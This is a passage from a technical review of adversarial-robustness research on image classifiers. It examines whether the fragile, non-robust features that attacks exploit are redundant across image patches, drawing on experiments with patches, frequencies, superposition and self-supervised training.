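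Under these assumptions, Li and Li prove that standard training leads a simple two-layer network to rely mainly on the fragile patterns. Early in training, the network's weight on a pattern grows at a rate that depends on the cube of the pattern's strength, summed over the patches that contain it. Their simulation has 16 patches per image, one with a robust pattern of strength 2 and 15 with a fragile pattern of strength 1. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the robust pattern and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the fragile one, so the network learns the fragile pattern faster. Once it can classify the images with that pattern, the loss is small and there is little pressure to learn anything else. Adversarial training starts the same way, but an attack of size 1.2 can cancel a pattern of strength 1 and not one of strength 2, and after about 150 rounds the network begins to shift to the robust pattern.

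We can also work out how redundant the label is from the simulation's settings. Each patch has 100 numbers with noise of 0.1 in each, so the noise has a total length of about 1, the same as the fragile pattern, but it is only 0.1 along the pattern's direction. Someone who knew the patterns could identify the class from any single patch with an error rate below one in a billion, so the label easily passes the strong redundancy test over patches. Within a class, though, the strengths are fixed and the noise is independent from patch to patch, so the patches share almost nothing beyond the label. To get within-class redundancy, we would have to add something to the model, such as a strength that varies from image to image, as we did with the ten thousand weak signals.

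Li and Li's model assumes that fragile patches outnumber robust ones, but they did not measure this. They support the assumption by pointing out that conspicuous features, such as a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, usually occupy only a few small patches, while most other patches look like noise. Their experiments on real images tested which features a network learns. Using the same method as Ilyas and colleagues, they made robust and non-robust versions of three datasets, including CIFAR-10, and tracked how well a network classified each version as it trained. The network learned mostly non-robust features under standard training, while adversarial training favoured robust ones. These results match the theory's predictions about learning, but they don't show that fragile patterns are spread across many patches, since the same results could occur if every fragile pattern sat in one corner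 of the image.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses Li and Li's description to study superposition, in which a network's layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A small network had to compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Elimadi multiplied 30 inputs, labeled robust, by 6 and the other 70, labeled non-robust, by 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust inputs at all four levels of sparsity tested. With standard training, a network kept all 100 inputs at two of those levels.

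Here too the weakness of the fragile features is an assumption, and an extreme one. By a rough calculation, the permitted attack has a length of about 1, while no fragile input is larger than 0.2. "Dense" also means different things in the two studies. In Li and Li's data, one fragile pattern recurs in many patches. In Elimadi's, there are many fragile features, each confined to a single input and independent of the rest. If we treat the 100 inputs as the parts, every fragile feature fails even the weak redundancy test, because its value cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. So we cannot tell whether any fragile feature is redundant just from knowing that there are many of them.

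An older argument seems to connect fragility with redundancy directly. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, claim that adversarial examples can exist only if a network's features are redundant. But they define redundancy as

H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X)),

where T(X) is everything the network extracts from an image X, and T_min(X) is the simplest summary that keeps all the information about the label. Their redundancy is surplus information inside the network, and it has nothing to do with whether separate parts of the image agree.

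An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the two meanings of redundancy differ. A network has to determine whether two binary inputs match, and it also receives an irrelevant third input. They tried nine settings of the weights on the third input. Only the setting that ignored it was right on all eight combinations of inputs, and the others were wrong on four or six. Suppose the inputs are three fair coins. A network that stores both the match and the third coin keeps 2 bits where 1 would be enough, so it has 1 bit of redundancy in Wang and colleagues' sense. In Wentworth and Lorell's sense, the third coin isn't redundant, because neither of the other coins reveals it. Conversely, a network that extracts only an image's label has no redundancy in Wang and colleagues' sense, even if every patch of the image reveals the label, which would make the label redundant in Wentworth and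 Lorell's sense.

The theorem's proof also has a gap, because it relies on the entropy that adversarial examples add to the network's features, and they add none if such images never occur naturally. Wang and colleagues found that altered images are harder to compress than the originals, as we would expect if attacks add irrelevant information, but the difference can be tiny. With one attack that searches for the smallest successful change, compressed CIFAR-10 images grew from 741.36 to 741.56 bytes. Neither the theorem nor these measurements show whether a fragile pattern recurs across an image.

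### Fragments of robust patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguish fragile features that respond to small pieces of robust patterns from those that respond to unrelated quirks of a dataset. They argue that standard networks use many of the first kind. For example, a network might recognise a dog by the texture of its nose. That texture is part of a pattern people also use, but on its own it may be faint enough for a small perturbation to change it.

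To test this, they trained networks to rely on fragile features and tested them on images designed to contain only robust features. They trained on relabelled adversarial examples, with either random labels or a fixed wrong label for each class. For testing, they rebuilt each test image from an unrelated one, as Ilyas and colleagues had for the robust dataset. If the fragile features were unconnected to the robust ones, a network that had learned only the fragile ones should do no better than chance on the rebuilt images.

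| Dataset | New labels in training | Accuracy on original test images | Accuracy on rebuilt test images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed wrong label | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | Fixed wrong label | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover images rebuilt using networks trained to resist attacks of different sizes. The rows with a fixed wrong label matter most, because robust feature leakage would lower accuracy there. In those rows, accuracy is only 1 to 4 points above chance on CIFAR-10, which is weak support, but about twice chance on ImageNet-9 (nine broad ImageNet classes), which is much stronger support.

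The test depends on the rebuilt images containing no separate fragile features, and Crawford and colleagues' results for the robust dataset cast doubt on that. The networks might therefore have recognised leftover fragile features unrelated to noses or whiskers. Crawford and colleagues' own explanation is still close to Springer's, but neither set of results shows which part of which pattern a network used.

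Springer and colleagues also argue that networks share robust features more widely than fragile ones. When they rebuilt CIFAR-10 images using a standard network, another standard network classified 58.3% of them correctly, compared with 79.9% when they used a slightly robust network. They suggest that many different fragments predict "dog" equally well, so each network may learn a different selection. The gap could also arise because a standard network's responses are easy to change. An image rebuilt with one still looks much like the unrelated image it started from, and the visible content of that image could cause the second network to misclassify it.

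*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, by Menn, Feng and colleagues, provides a second line of evidence. A perturbation made for one network usually looks like noise. The researchers suspected that part of this noise is specific to each network and would cancel out in an average. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they made perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

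The averaged perturbations showed recognisable outlines, such as the shape of a shark. People who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the photograph's class from the list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 5%. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations was 56.0% accurate on the averages and 5.5% accurate on perturbations from a single network. The averages also worked better as attacks. When the researchers changed each pixel value by 0.02, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to 63.3% with perturbations from a single network and to 13.2% with the averaged ones.

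Menn and colleagues then split each averaged perturbation along the outline of the labelled object. The part inside the outline reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack method. The part outside reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though it covered more of the picture. This result counts against a simple form of the spread-signal account, in which every patch matters equally, but it is compatible with weak signals spread only over the object.

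It is less clear that the outlines are the fragile features themselves. These attacks aimed for any wrong answer, and the shapes were mostly inverted versions of the original object, which lower its contrast. Averaging also removes whatever differs between networks, which may include some fragile features. In the relabelling experiments, the perturbation has to add evidence for a new class, and the results for attacks of that kind were weaker. When the attacks turned a hen into a cock, the averages gave it a larger, redder crest, but for very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes from different networks tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from relabelled images, but they have not shown this, at least for distant classes.

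If fragile features are fragments of larger robust patterns, their redundancy depends on how much of the image the larger pattern covers. A trace of fur texture may appear in every patch that covers the animal, while a trace of the nose appears in only one. Patches could also share information within a class, as in the example of poodles and terriers, but this account predicts that most of that shared information would disappear once we control for the robust pattern.

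### Artifacts of the dataset

Fragile features could also be patterns that predict the label only because of how people gathered or processed the images. Springer and colleagues describe these patterns as independent of the robust features in the image. *Natural Jammers* reports that the prevailing view is that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts", which is close to this account.

Evidence for this view includes experiments in which fragile features stop working when conditions change. Mouton and colleagues compared networks with standard and adversarial training on medical images, first on ordinary test images and then on an existing public set of damaged copies, with blurring, noise, compression and similar changes. These are the results for two of their five collections, tissue slides and retinal scans:

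| Images | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Fragile features seem to help a network on images like those in its training set and hurt it badly on damaged ones. But a feature can be fragile without being an artifact. Blurring a tissue slide also destroys the fine texture of real cells, and that texture may well be a sign of disease. Researchers would need images from independent sources to find out whether the features are artifacts, and Mouton and colleagues name this as a gap in their study. In the pneumonia collection, the network trained only on fragile features still did well on the damaged images, so some fragile features survive damage better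 than others.

The earlier finding that non-robust features are of little use in training without labels also suggests that they are shortcuts. But a real property of an animal could also be useful for one task and not another, so the finding doesn't establish that they are artifacts. Springer and colleagues' results limit how much artifacts can explain, since features unrelated to robust patterns should not have helped on the rebuilt images. With fixed wrong labels, accuracy on ImageNet-9 was 38.3% on the original images and at most 24.4% on the rebuilt ones, and artifacts that the rebuilding removed could still account for part of the difference.

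Artifacts could be highly redundant within a single image. Compression marks and sensor noise leave traces in most of a picture, but a hospital's printed marker appears in one corner. A trace that covers the whole picture could also show strong within-class redundancy. Suppose one camera took 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, and a second camera took the rest. A feature that identifies the camera has a usefulness of 0.6. Knowing that a picture shows a dog leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which camera took it, and if every patch reveals the camera, the patches share all 0.72 bits.

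Such a feature would meet the redundancy criterion across patches more convincingly than Li and Li's fragile pattern, even though it has nothing to do with dogs. It should fail when the parts are images from different sources, or when the patches come from pictures already known to share a camera.

### Faults in the network

In all the accounts so far, the photographs contain a useful pattern. A network can also be vulnerable in a direction that means nothing in the data. Nakkiran produced adversarial examples of this kind by changing how the attack searches for them. An ordinary attack moves the image towards whatever the network uses as evidence for the wrong class, which may include patterns that other networks also use. Nakkiran's attack also had to keep ten other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, confident in the correct class.

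The altered CIFAR-10 images fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network gave the intended wrong label for only 0.8% of them. For ordinary adversarial examples, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of image:

| Training images | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 23.7% | 40.4% |
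| Nakkiran's examples | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible objects together with their wrong labels, and apparently gained nothing useful from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which a network becomes fragile even though the data has no fragile pattern. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a large network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 could reverse its classification of nearly all test images. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Any pixel reveals the colour of the image, so colour is both robust and about as redundant as a feature can be. An attack on a network can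 therefore be misleading about the data the network learned from.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought the result supported their view, since perturbations that don't transfer taught a new network nothing. Crawford and colleagues found that small perturbations often exploit faults peculiar to one network, while larger ones mostly change patterns that several networks have learned. When they applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to the altered images, about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the intended wrong label, but about 86% of those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. They think the two kinds of adversarial example lie on a continuum, so a perturbation may exploit a little of both the network's own faults and the shared patterns.

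For a pure fault, there is no useful pattern whose redundancy we could test. Researchers could still calculate how well each patch predicts the network's response, because that response is a function of the image. But if the direction the attack exploits is unrelated to the label in unaltered images, it doesn't meet the definition of a non-robust feature.

Superposition could produce faults that are more systematic than Nakkiran's. A layer with 20 dimensions can store 100 features by giving each its own direction, as long as only a few are active at once. The directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly changes the readings of others. If feature j has strength a_j and direction v_j of length 1, the network reads its strength as

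a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary images most of the a_i are zero and the sum is small. An adversary can nudge many of them at once. For example, if 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, raising each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but drew no firm conclusion about how much this explains vulnerability in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue more strongly that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. They trained 30 small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active to control the amount of superposition. Vulnerability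 generally rose with superposition, except for a drop where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. They also found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results are indirect, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes without a way to change it in a real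 network.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) reports evidence against a simple link between robustness and the number of features a network uses. Adversarial training sometimes increased the estimated number of features while also making the network more robust. This happened when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare. With harder tasks or smaller networks, the number fell, as Gorton and Lewis would expect.

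Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain how faults of this kind could transfer between networks. They trained small networks on artificial data and controlled which features tended to occur together. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When a single overall pattern governed which features occurred together, all the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. When a network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

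Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers whose last layer they had narrowed. On CIFAR-10, with two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between the classes' directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains attacks much better when the network is severely compressed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

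This explanation makes transfer between networks weaker evidence that fragile patterns exist in the world. Two networks could share a weakness because the same ordinary features occur together in their training data, leading both to store those features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues note that the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another. Fragility would then depend on how the network stores the feature, unlike redundancy over patches, which would be a property of the images.

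The superposition account still has to explain the relabelling experiments, in which networks learned something useful from perturbations alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, but they did not test this. If they are right, the useful part of a perturbation is a set of ordinary features, each as redundant as it would be in any other network. There would be little interference to measure in unaltered images, because it depends on combinations of features that rarely occur in them.

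### Predictions for a redundancy test

The following predictions assume that the parts are patches covering the object, and that researchers calculate the feature from one patch and try to predict it from another. These predictions are inferences from each account, and most of the researchers discussed here did not address redundancy over patches.

| Account | Redundancy over patches | Within-class redundancy | Result that would set it apart |
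|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signals in many patches | High, because most patches reveal the label | Almost none, unless the signal's strength varies between images | More patches contain the fragile pattern than the robust one |
| Fragments of robust patterns | High for repeated textures, low for single parts such as a nose | Some, where the larger pattern varies within the class | The shared information mostly disappears once we know the robust pattern |
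| Dataset artifacts | High for traces across the whole image, low for local marks | Possibly high, if each class comes from several sources | The shared information disappears once we know the source, and the feature fails across sources |
| Faults in the network | No useful pattern to test or, with superposition, the same as for the ordinary features involved | No useful pattern to test or, with superposition, the same as for the ordinary features involved | For faults peculiar to one network, newly trained networks neither make the same errors nor learn from the perturbations. With superposition, changing how a network stores its features changes their fragility but not their redundancy in the images |

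## Indirect evidence from patches, frequencies, scales and training methods

Several researchers have limited a network's input or changed its training, and their results bear on whether fragile patterns repeat across an image. None measured H(Λ|Xᵢ) for a fragile feature, so most of the results have more than one explanation.

### Small patches and single pixels

If fragile features are weak signals in many patches, most patches should reveal the class. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier, BagNet, that comes close to testing this. It is a version of the ResNet-50 network that processes each small square of the image separately. It computes 2,048 numbers for each square and uses them to score every ImageNet class. It then averages the scores over all the squares and picks the class with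 the highest average, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result.

With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, the BagNet ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6% of test images. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image, it did so for 80.5%, which matches AlexNet, a 2012 network that uses the whole image.

These figures show how well the average over all squares predicts the class, but not how well a single square does. Suppose an image has 36 squares. If each gives the correct class a score of 1, the average is 1. If one square gives it 36 and the others give it 0, the average is also 1. The class is redundant over squares only in the first case. Even if a single square gave 87.6% top-five accuracy, up to 3.8 of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,000 classes could remain unknown.

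Brendel and Bethge also replaced every score with a one or a zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold. For some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original, so the BagNet doesn't depend on a few extreme scores. But most of the evidence came from squares on or around the object, and background such as the forest behind a deer contributed very little. The class would therefore probably fail the strong test if it included all squares, but might pass if it included only those that cover the object.

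They also found that in VGG-16, an ordinary network, covering several well-separated squares at once changed the class score by about the sum of the changes from covering each one alone. A network that adds up evidence this way can't be relying on information that exists only in combinations of distant squares, as in the example of the two matching coins. Deeper ordinary networks relied more on combinations of distant squares.

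In another test, Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 squares, each 8 by 8 pixels, that a BagNet ranked as most informative. These make up at most 13% of the image. The average probability of the leading class fell to between 0.15 and 0.19 in VGG-16, and to between 0.37 and 0.39 in the much deeper ResNet-152. The rest of the image might be unable to replace the lost evidence, or the networks might do badly because standard training doesn't include images with covered squares. In the second case, the remaining pixels could still be enough to identify the class.

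Brendel and Bethge conclude that current networks rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities", which resembles the account of weak signals in many patches. But they did not test whether these regularities are fragile, and their examples are easy to see. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their text. They often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. The study shows that local evidence is plentiful, but some or most of it may be robust.

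In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the relabelling experiment with attacks that could change only a few pixels of each image. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on each.

| Images | Pixels the attack could change | Accuracy with random wrong labels | Accuracy with the next class as the label |
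|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 of 784 | 28.4% | 0.71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35 of 784 | 10.5% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 54.9% | 16.8% |

On CIFAR-10, changes to about 15% of the pixels can carry enough information for a network to learn something about the classes. This is not evidence that the other 85% carry the same information, because the attack chose the pixels with the greatest effect on the original network, separately for each image. The new network might have learned much less from a different set of 150 pixels.

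The changes also weren't small. The attack limited how many pixels could change but not by how much. Changing 150 values by 0.3 each, for example, gives a perturbation of length 3.7, while the usual limit is 0.5. Large changes can strengthen robust features, so leakage could explain much of the 54.9%. Shifted labels, which guard against this, gave only 16.8%. An ordinary perturbation of length 0.5, which could alter every pixel, gave 42.8% with shifted labels. The useful pattern may therefore extend well beyond 150 pixels, but the two attacks have such different limits that the comparison is only suggestive.

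On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with shifted labels was far below chance, so the networks had learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels can't overwrite an item of clothing that fills much of the picture. We would expect this if the visible object is redundant, since the unchanged pixels still show what it is.

They also added perturbations to images of random noise, which contain no visible object. Networks trained on these images reached 33.2% accuracy on real MNIST digits with the few-pixel attack, and 27.9% with an attack that could alter every pixel but limited the perturbation's length. On CIFAR-10, neither attack gave accuracy above chance. The researchers suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to transfer what it learns.

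Their theory helps explain what a perturbation contains. For a simple network with one hidden layer, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to one another, the perturbation that moves an image towards the label t (+1 or −1) is

η = ε·t·(Σ λₖyₖxₖ) / ‖Σ λₖyₖxₖ‖,

where xₖ and yₖ are the training images and their labels, and the λₖ are positive weights. The sum adds the images of one class and subtracts those of the other. Apart from its sign, the perturbation is therefore the same for every image.

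In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), the same researchers remove the assumption about right angles but require a very wide network. The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, but the weights now depend on the image being attacked. They point out that a single perturbation could contain information about the entire training set.

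Each patch of such a perturbation is a weighted sum of the corresponding patches in the training images. Anyone who knows the overall pattern can therefore read the target label from any patch where the pattern isn't zero, if they can separate the perturbation from the underlying image. The label is redundant across these patches because the attack pushes every patch towards the same class. An unaltered photograph of a cat needn't contain evidence for "cat" in every patch, so redundancy in perturbations doesn't show that natural images are redundant.

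We also can't infer that a feature is redundant from the fact that a network has learned it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of one pixel revealed the label. Networks trained on these images relied on that single pixel and did poorly when it was removed, even though the digit was still legible.

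### Detail too fine to see

The main experiments by Yin and colleagues divide images by frequency. In one, they kept only the finest detail in ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on the result. This detail was so faint that they had to amplify it to make it visible in print, yet the network classified more than 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In another, they kept only the coarsest detail, which turned the pictures into blobs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%.

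With 1,000 equally common classes, the label has about 10 bits of entropy. The 50% accuracy means that the fine detail provides at least 4 bits of information about the label, and the 30% accuracy means that the coarse detail provides at least 2.1. A better classifier might extract more, but the experiment doesn't show that either kind of detail is enough to determine the label.

It also doesn't show that fine and coarse detail share anything apart from the label. Fur texture and a yellowish shape on a green background could both indicate "leopard" without helping to predict each other among pictures of leopards.

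Yin and colleagues also did not test smaller areas of the filtered images. Unlike a slow change in brightness across the whole picture, fine detail can fit in a small patch, so it could in principle repeat in many patches. But it could also be concentrated along a few edges.

High frequencies are a natural place to look for fragile features. By Goh's formula, a feature is fragile if images vary little in its direction, and natural images vary much less at high frequencies than at low ones. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) finds that attacks focus mainly on high frequencies, and that standard networks rely on these frequencies more than robust networks do.

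However, fragile features and high-frequency features aren't the same. Yin and colleagues added single waves to CIFAR-10 images and measured networks' error rates. A standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest. On images with random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training also lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

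*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, reports that other studies found similar weaknesses at low frequencies. It also describes evidence that networks need high frequencies to recognise some classes accurately, so fine detail isn't always a dispensable shortcut.

The strength of each frequency doesn't fully describe a pattern either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. This lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog and the matching noise differ in how their waves line up across the picture, and this alignment determines what each patch contains.

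If a fragile pattern consists entirely of fine detail, the coarse frequency band contains information about the pattern's value only through the label or another property correlated with the pattern. The pattern would then fail the within-class redundancy test over frequency bands, even if it appeared in every patch. The success of classifiers on fine detail is therefore good evidence that images contain useful patterns people can't see, but weak evidence about whether those patterns are redundant.

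### Training without labels

All the networks discussed so far in this section learned from labelled images. Self-supervised methods train a network on images without labels, and two common methods reward the network for learning what different parts of an image have in common.

Masked image modelling hides some of an image's patches and trains a network to fill them in from the others. The visible patches help only if they carry information about the hidden ones.

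Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, usually by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar outputs, and to give copies of different images different outputs. To match two crops, it has to use something that both contain.

Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images. They receive every patch, though in a noisy form, so they depend less on information shared between patches.

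*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* compares how well these methods learn from robust and non-robust features. The researchers used Ilyas and colleagues' method to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained an encoder on each version without using the labels. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only weighted sums of the encoder's outputs, on the same altered images with their labels. They tested the encoder and probe together on ordinary images.

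They report relative usefulness, which is a method's accuracy after training on the altered images divided by its accuracy with the original images. A value of 1 means the altered images work as well as the originals.

| Dataset | Features | Masked image modelling | Contrastive learning | Diffusion | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
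| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

The non-robust version of CIFAR-10 was slightly more useful than the robust one for training with labels, but much less useful for training without labels, whichever method was used. The gap without labels was even wider on Tiny-ImageNet. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training, and that truly useful features should work for many.

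Masked image modelling and contrastive learning reward information that patches or crops share, and both learned little from the non-robust images. Diffusion, which hides no patches, did best of the three on both datasets. One possible explanation is that non-robust features aren't redundant, but there are several others.

### Why low usefulness need not mean low redundancy

The most important alternative explanation is that the fragile patterns were too faint for the self-supervised methods to reward. Redundancy is measured in bits, and a faint pattern can carry as many bits as a strong one. But masked image modelling penalises the squared error in predicted pixel values, so it gives faint patterns very little weight.

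The image with ten thousand weak signals shows how large this difference can be. Each pixel has a signal of 0.05 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A network that used one half of the image to predict the signal in the other would lower its average squared error from 1.0025 to 1, or only 0.25%. The label is highly redundant over the halves, but learning it would barely reduce the training loss in masked image modelling.

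The non-robust version of CIFAR-10 has a similar problem. The researchers limited each perturbation to a length of 0.5, so the average squared change in its 3,072 pixel values is at most 0.00008. If the pixel values in ordinary images have a standard deviation of about 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, nearly 800 times as large. Even if the network could predict the perturbation in the hidden patches perfectly from the visible ones, this would help it much less than guessing the colours slightly better.

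Contrastive learning doesn't penalise errors in brightness, but it can still miss faint patterns because its task requires little information. The researchers trained on 512 images at a time, and picking out one image from 512 takes only 9 bits. If the colours and shapes that both crops share provide those bits, learning anything else would do little to improve the network's performance on the task. Recolouring and resizing the crops may also damage a faint pattern, even one that appears in every patch of the original image.

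The comparison with robust features is also somewhat uneven. The visible content of a robust image usually matches its label, but in a non-robust image only the faint perturbation does. Training with labels favours the perturbation because nothing else predicts the label. A self-supervised method has no labels, so it mostly learns about the visible content.

The results for non-robust features are also well above zero. A contrastive encoder in the same study reached 78.51% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If that was the baseline for the table, a relative usefulness of 0.433 means an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of the non-robust information evidently reached the probe, but this doesn't prove that contrastive training caused the encoder to keep it, since even an untrained network preserves some information about its input.

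Another concern is that these non-robust features came from a classifier trained with labels, which may prefer fragile patterns that predict the class, whether or not they repeat across the image. The use of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the robust features also came from a classifier trained with them and worked well with every method. But one network uses only some of the fragile patterns in photographs, and others might be easier to learn without labels.

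The linear probe could also miss information that the encoder has kept. If the label depends on whether two of the encoder's outputs match, as with the matching coins, no weighted sum of the two always gives the right label. But the same kind of probe recovered robust features without difficulty, so this objection works only if the encoders store fragile features in a more complicated way than robust ones, which the study doesn't test.

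Self-supervised networks also have fragile features of their own. In a further experiment, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports what happened when the researchers built non-robust CIFAR-10 datasets from self-supervised networks, starting each image from random noise. They then trained new networks on these images by all four methods:

| Source of the fragile features | With labels | Contrastive learning | Masked image modelling | Diffusion |
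|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked image modelling | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each kind of fragile feature was most useful to the training method it came from, although for masked image modelling the margin over contrastive learning was tiny. The researchers take this as more evidence that fragile features are shortcuts specific to each method.

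The 60.02% in the first row is also evidence that different parts of an image can share fragile patterns. Contrastive training rewarded the network for keeping these patterns only if they helped it match two crops of the same image. This is some of the best indirect evidence for redundancy, but the two crops can overlap, so they may share the same pixels rather than separate copies of the information. The patterns also come from images that the researchers optimised, so they may be much more regular than anything in a photograph.

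Starting from photographs instead of noise lowered accuracy in the contrastive case from 60.02% to 41.80%. We would expect this drop if visible content competes with the fragile pattern for the network's capacity.

Differences in network design may also explain some of the results. The researchers used a vision transformer for masked image modelling, a U-Net for diffusion and ResNets for the other two methods, and we have seen that some architectures learn a ResNet's fragile features more readily than others. But design can't explain all of the results. In a separate test, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet trained with labels and one trained by contrastive learning.

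Even this gap depends on the details of the attack. The researchers attacked a contrastive encoder and measured the accuracy of a classifier built on it, which was 78.51% without an attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered accuracy only to 70.31%. Accuracy fell to 59.76% when they removed the random alterations and an extra layer used only in training, and to 33.20% when they just pushed the encoder's output away from its original value. On the network trained with labels, an attack aimed directly at the classifier's answers lowered accuracy to 0.78%. The researchers accept that the boundary between methods isn't absolute.

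The study is good evidence that the fragile features of a standard classifier aren't a prominent part of what self-supervised networks learn. It is much weaker evidence about whether those features are redundant, because a pattern can be in every patch and still be too faint to have much effect on what these methods learn.

### Several resolutions at once

Classifiers that use several resolutions seem to offer another way to separate fragile features from familiar ones, because a pattern that survives in a small, blurred copy of an image is more likely to be one that people can see. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built such a classifier in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, inspired partly by the human eye, which makes tiny involuntary movements and sees objects at different levels of blur.

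They made four copies of each CIFAR image, measuring 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on each side. They added random noise to each copy, shifted it by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour. They then enlarged the smaller copies to the original size and gave all four to the network together.

They also predicted the class from several layers of the network. An attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers with features that still indicate a dog. Their method of combining the predictions prevents one very confident layer from determining the result alone.

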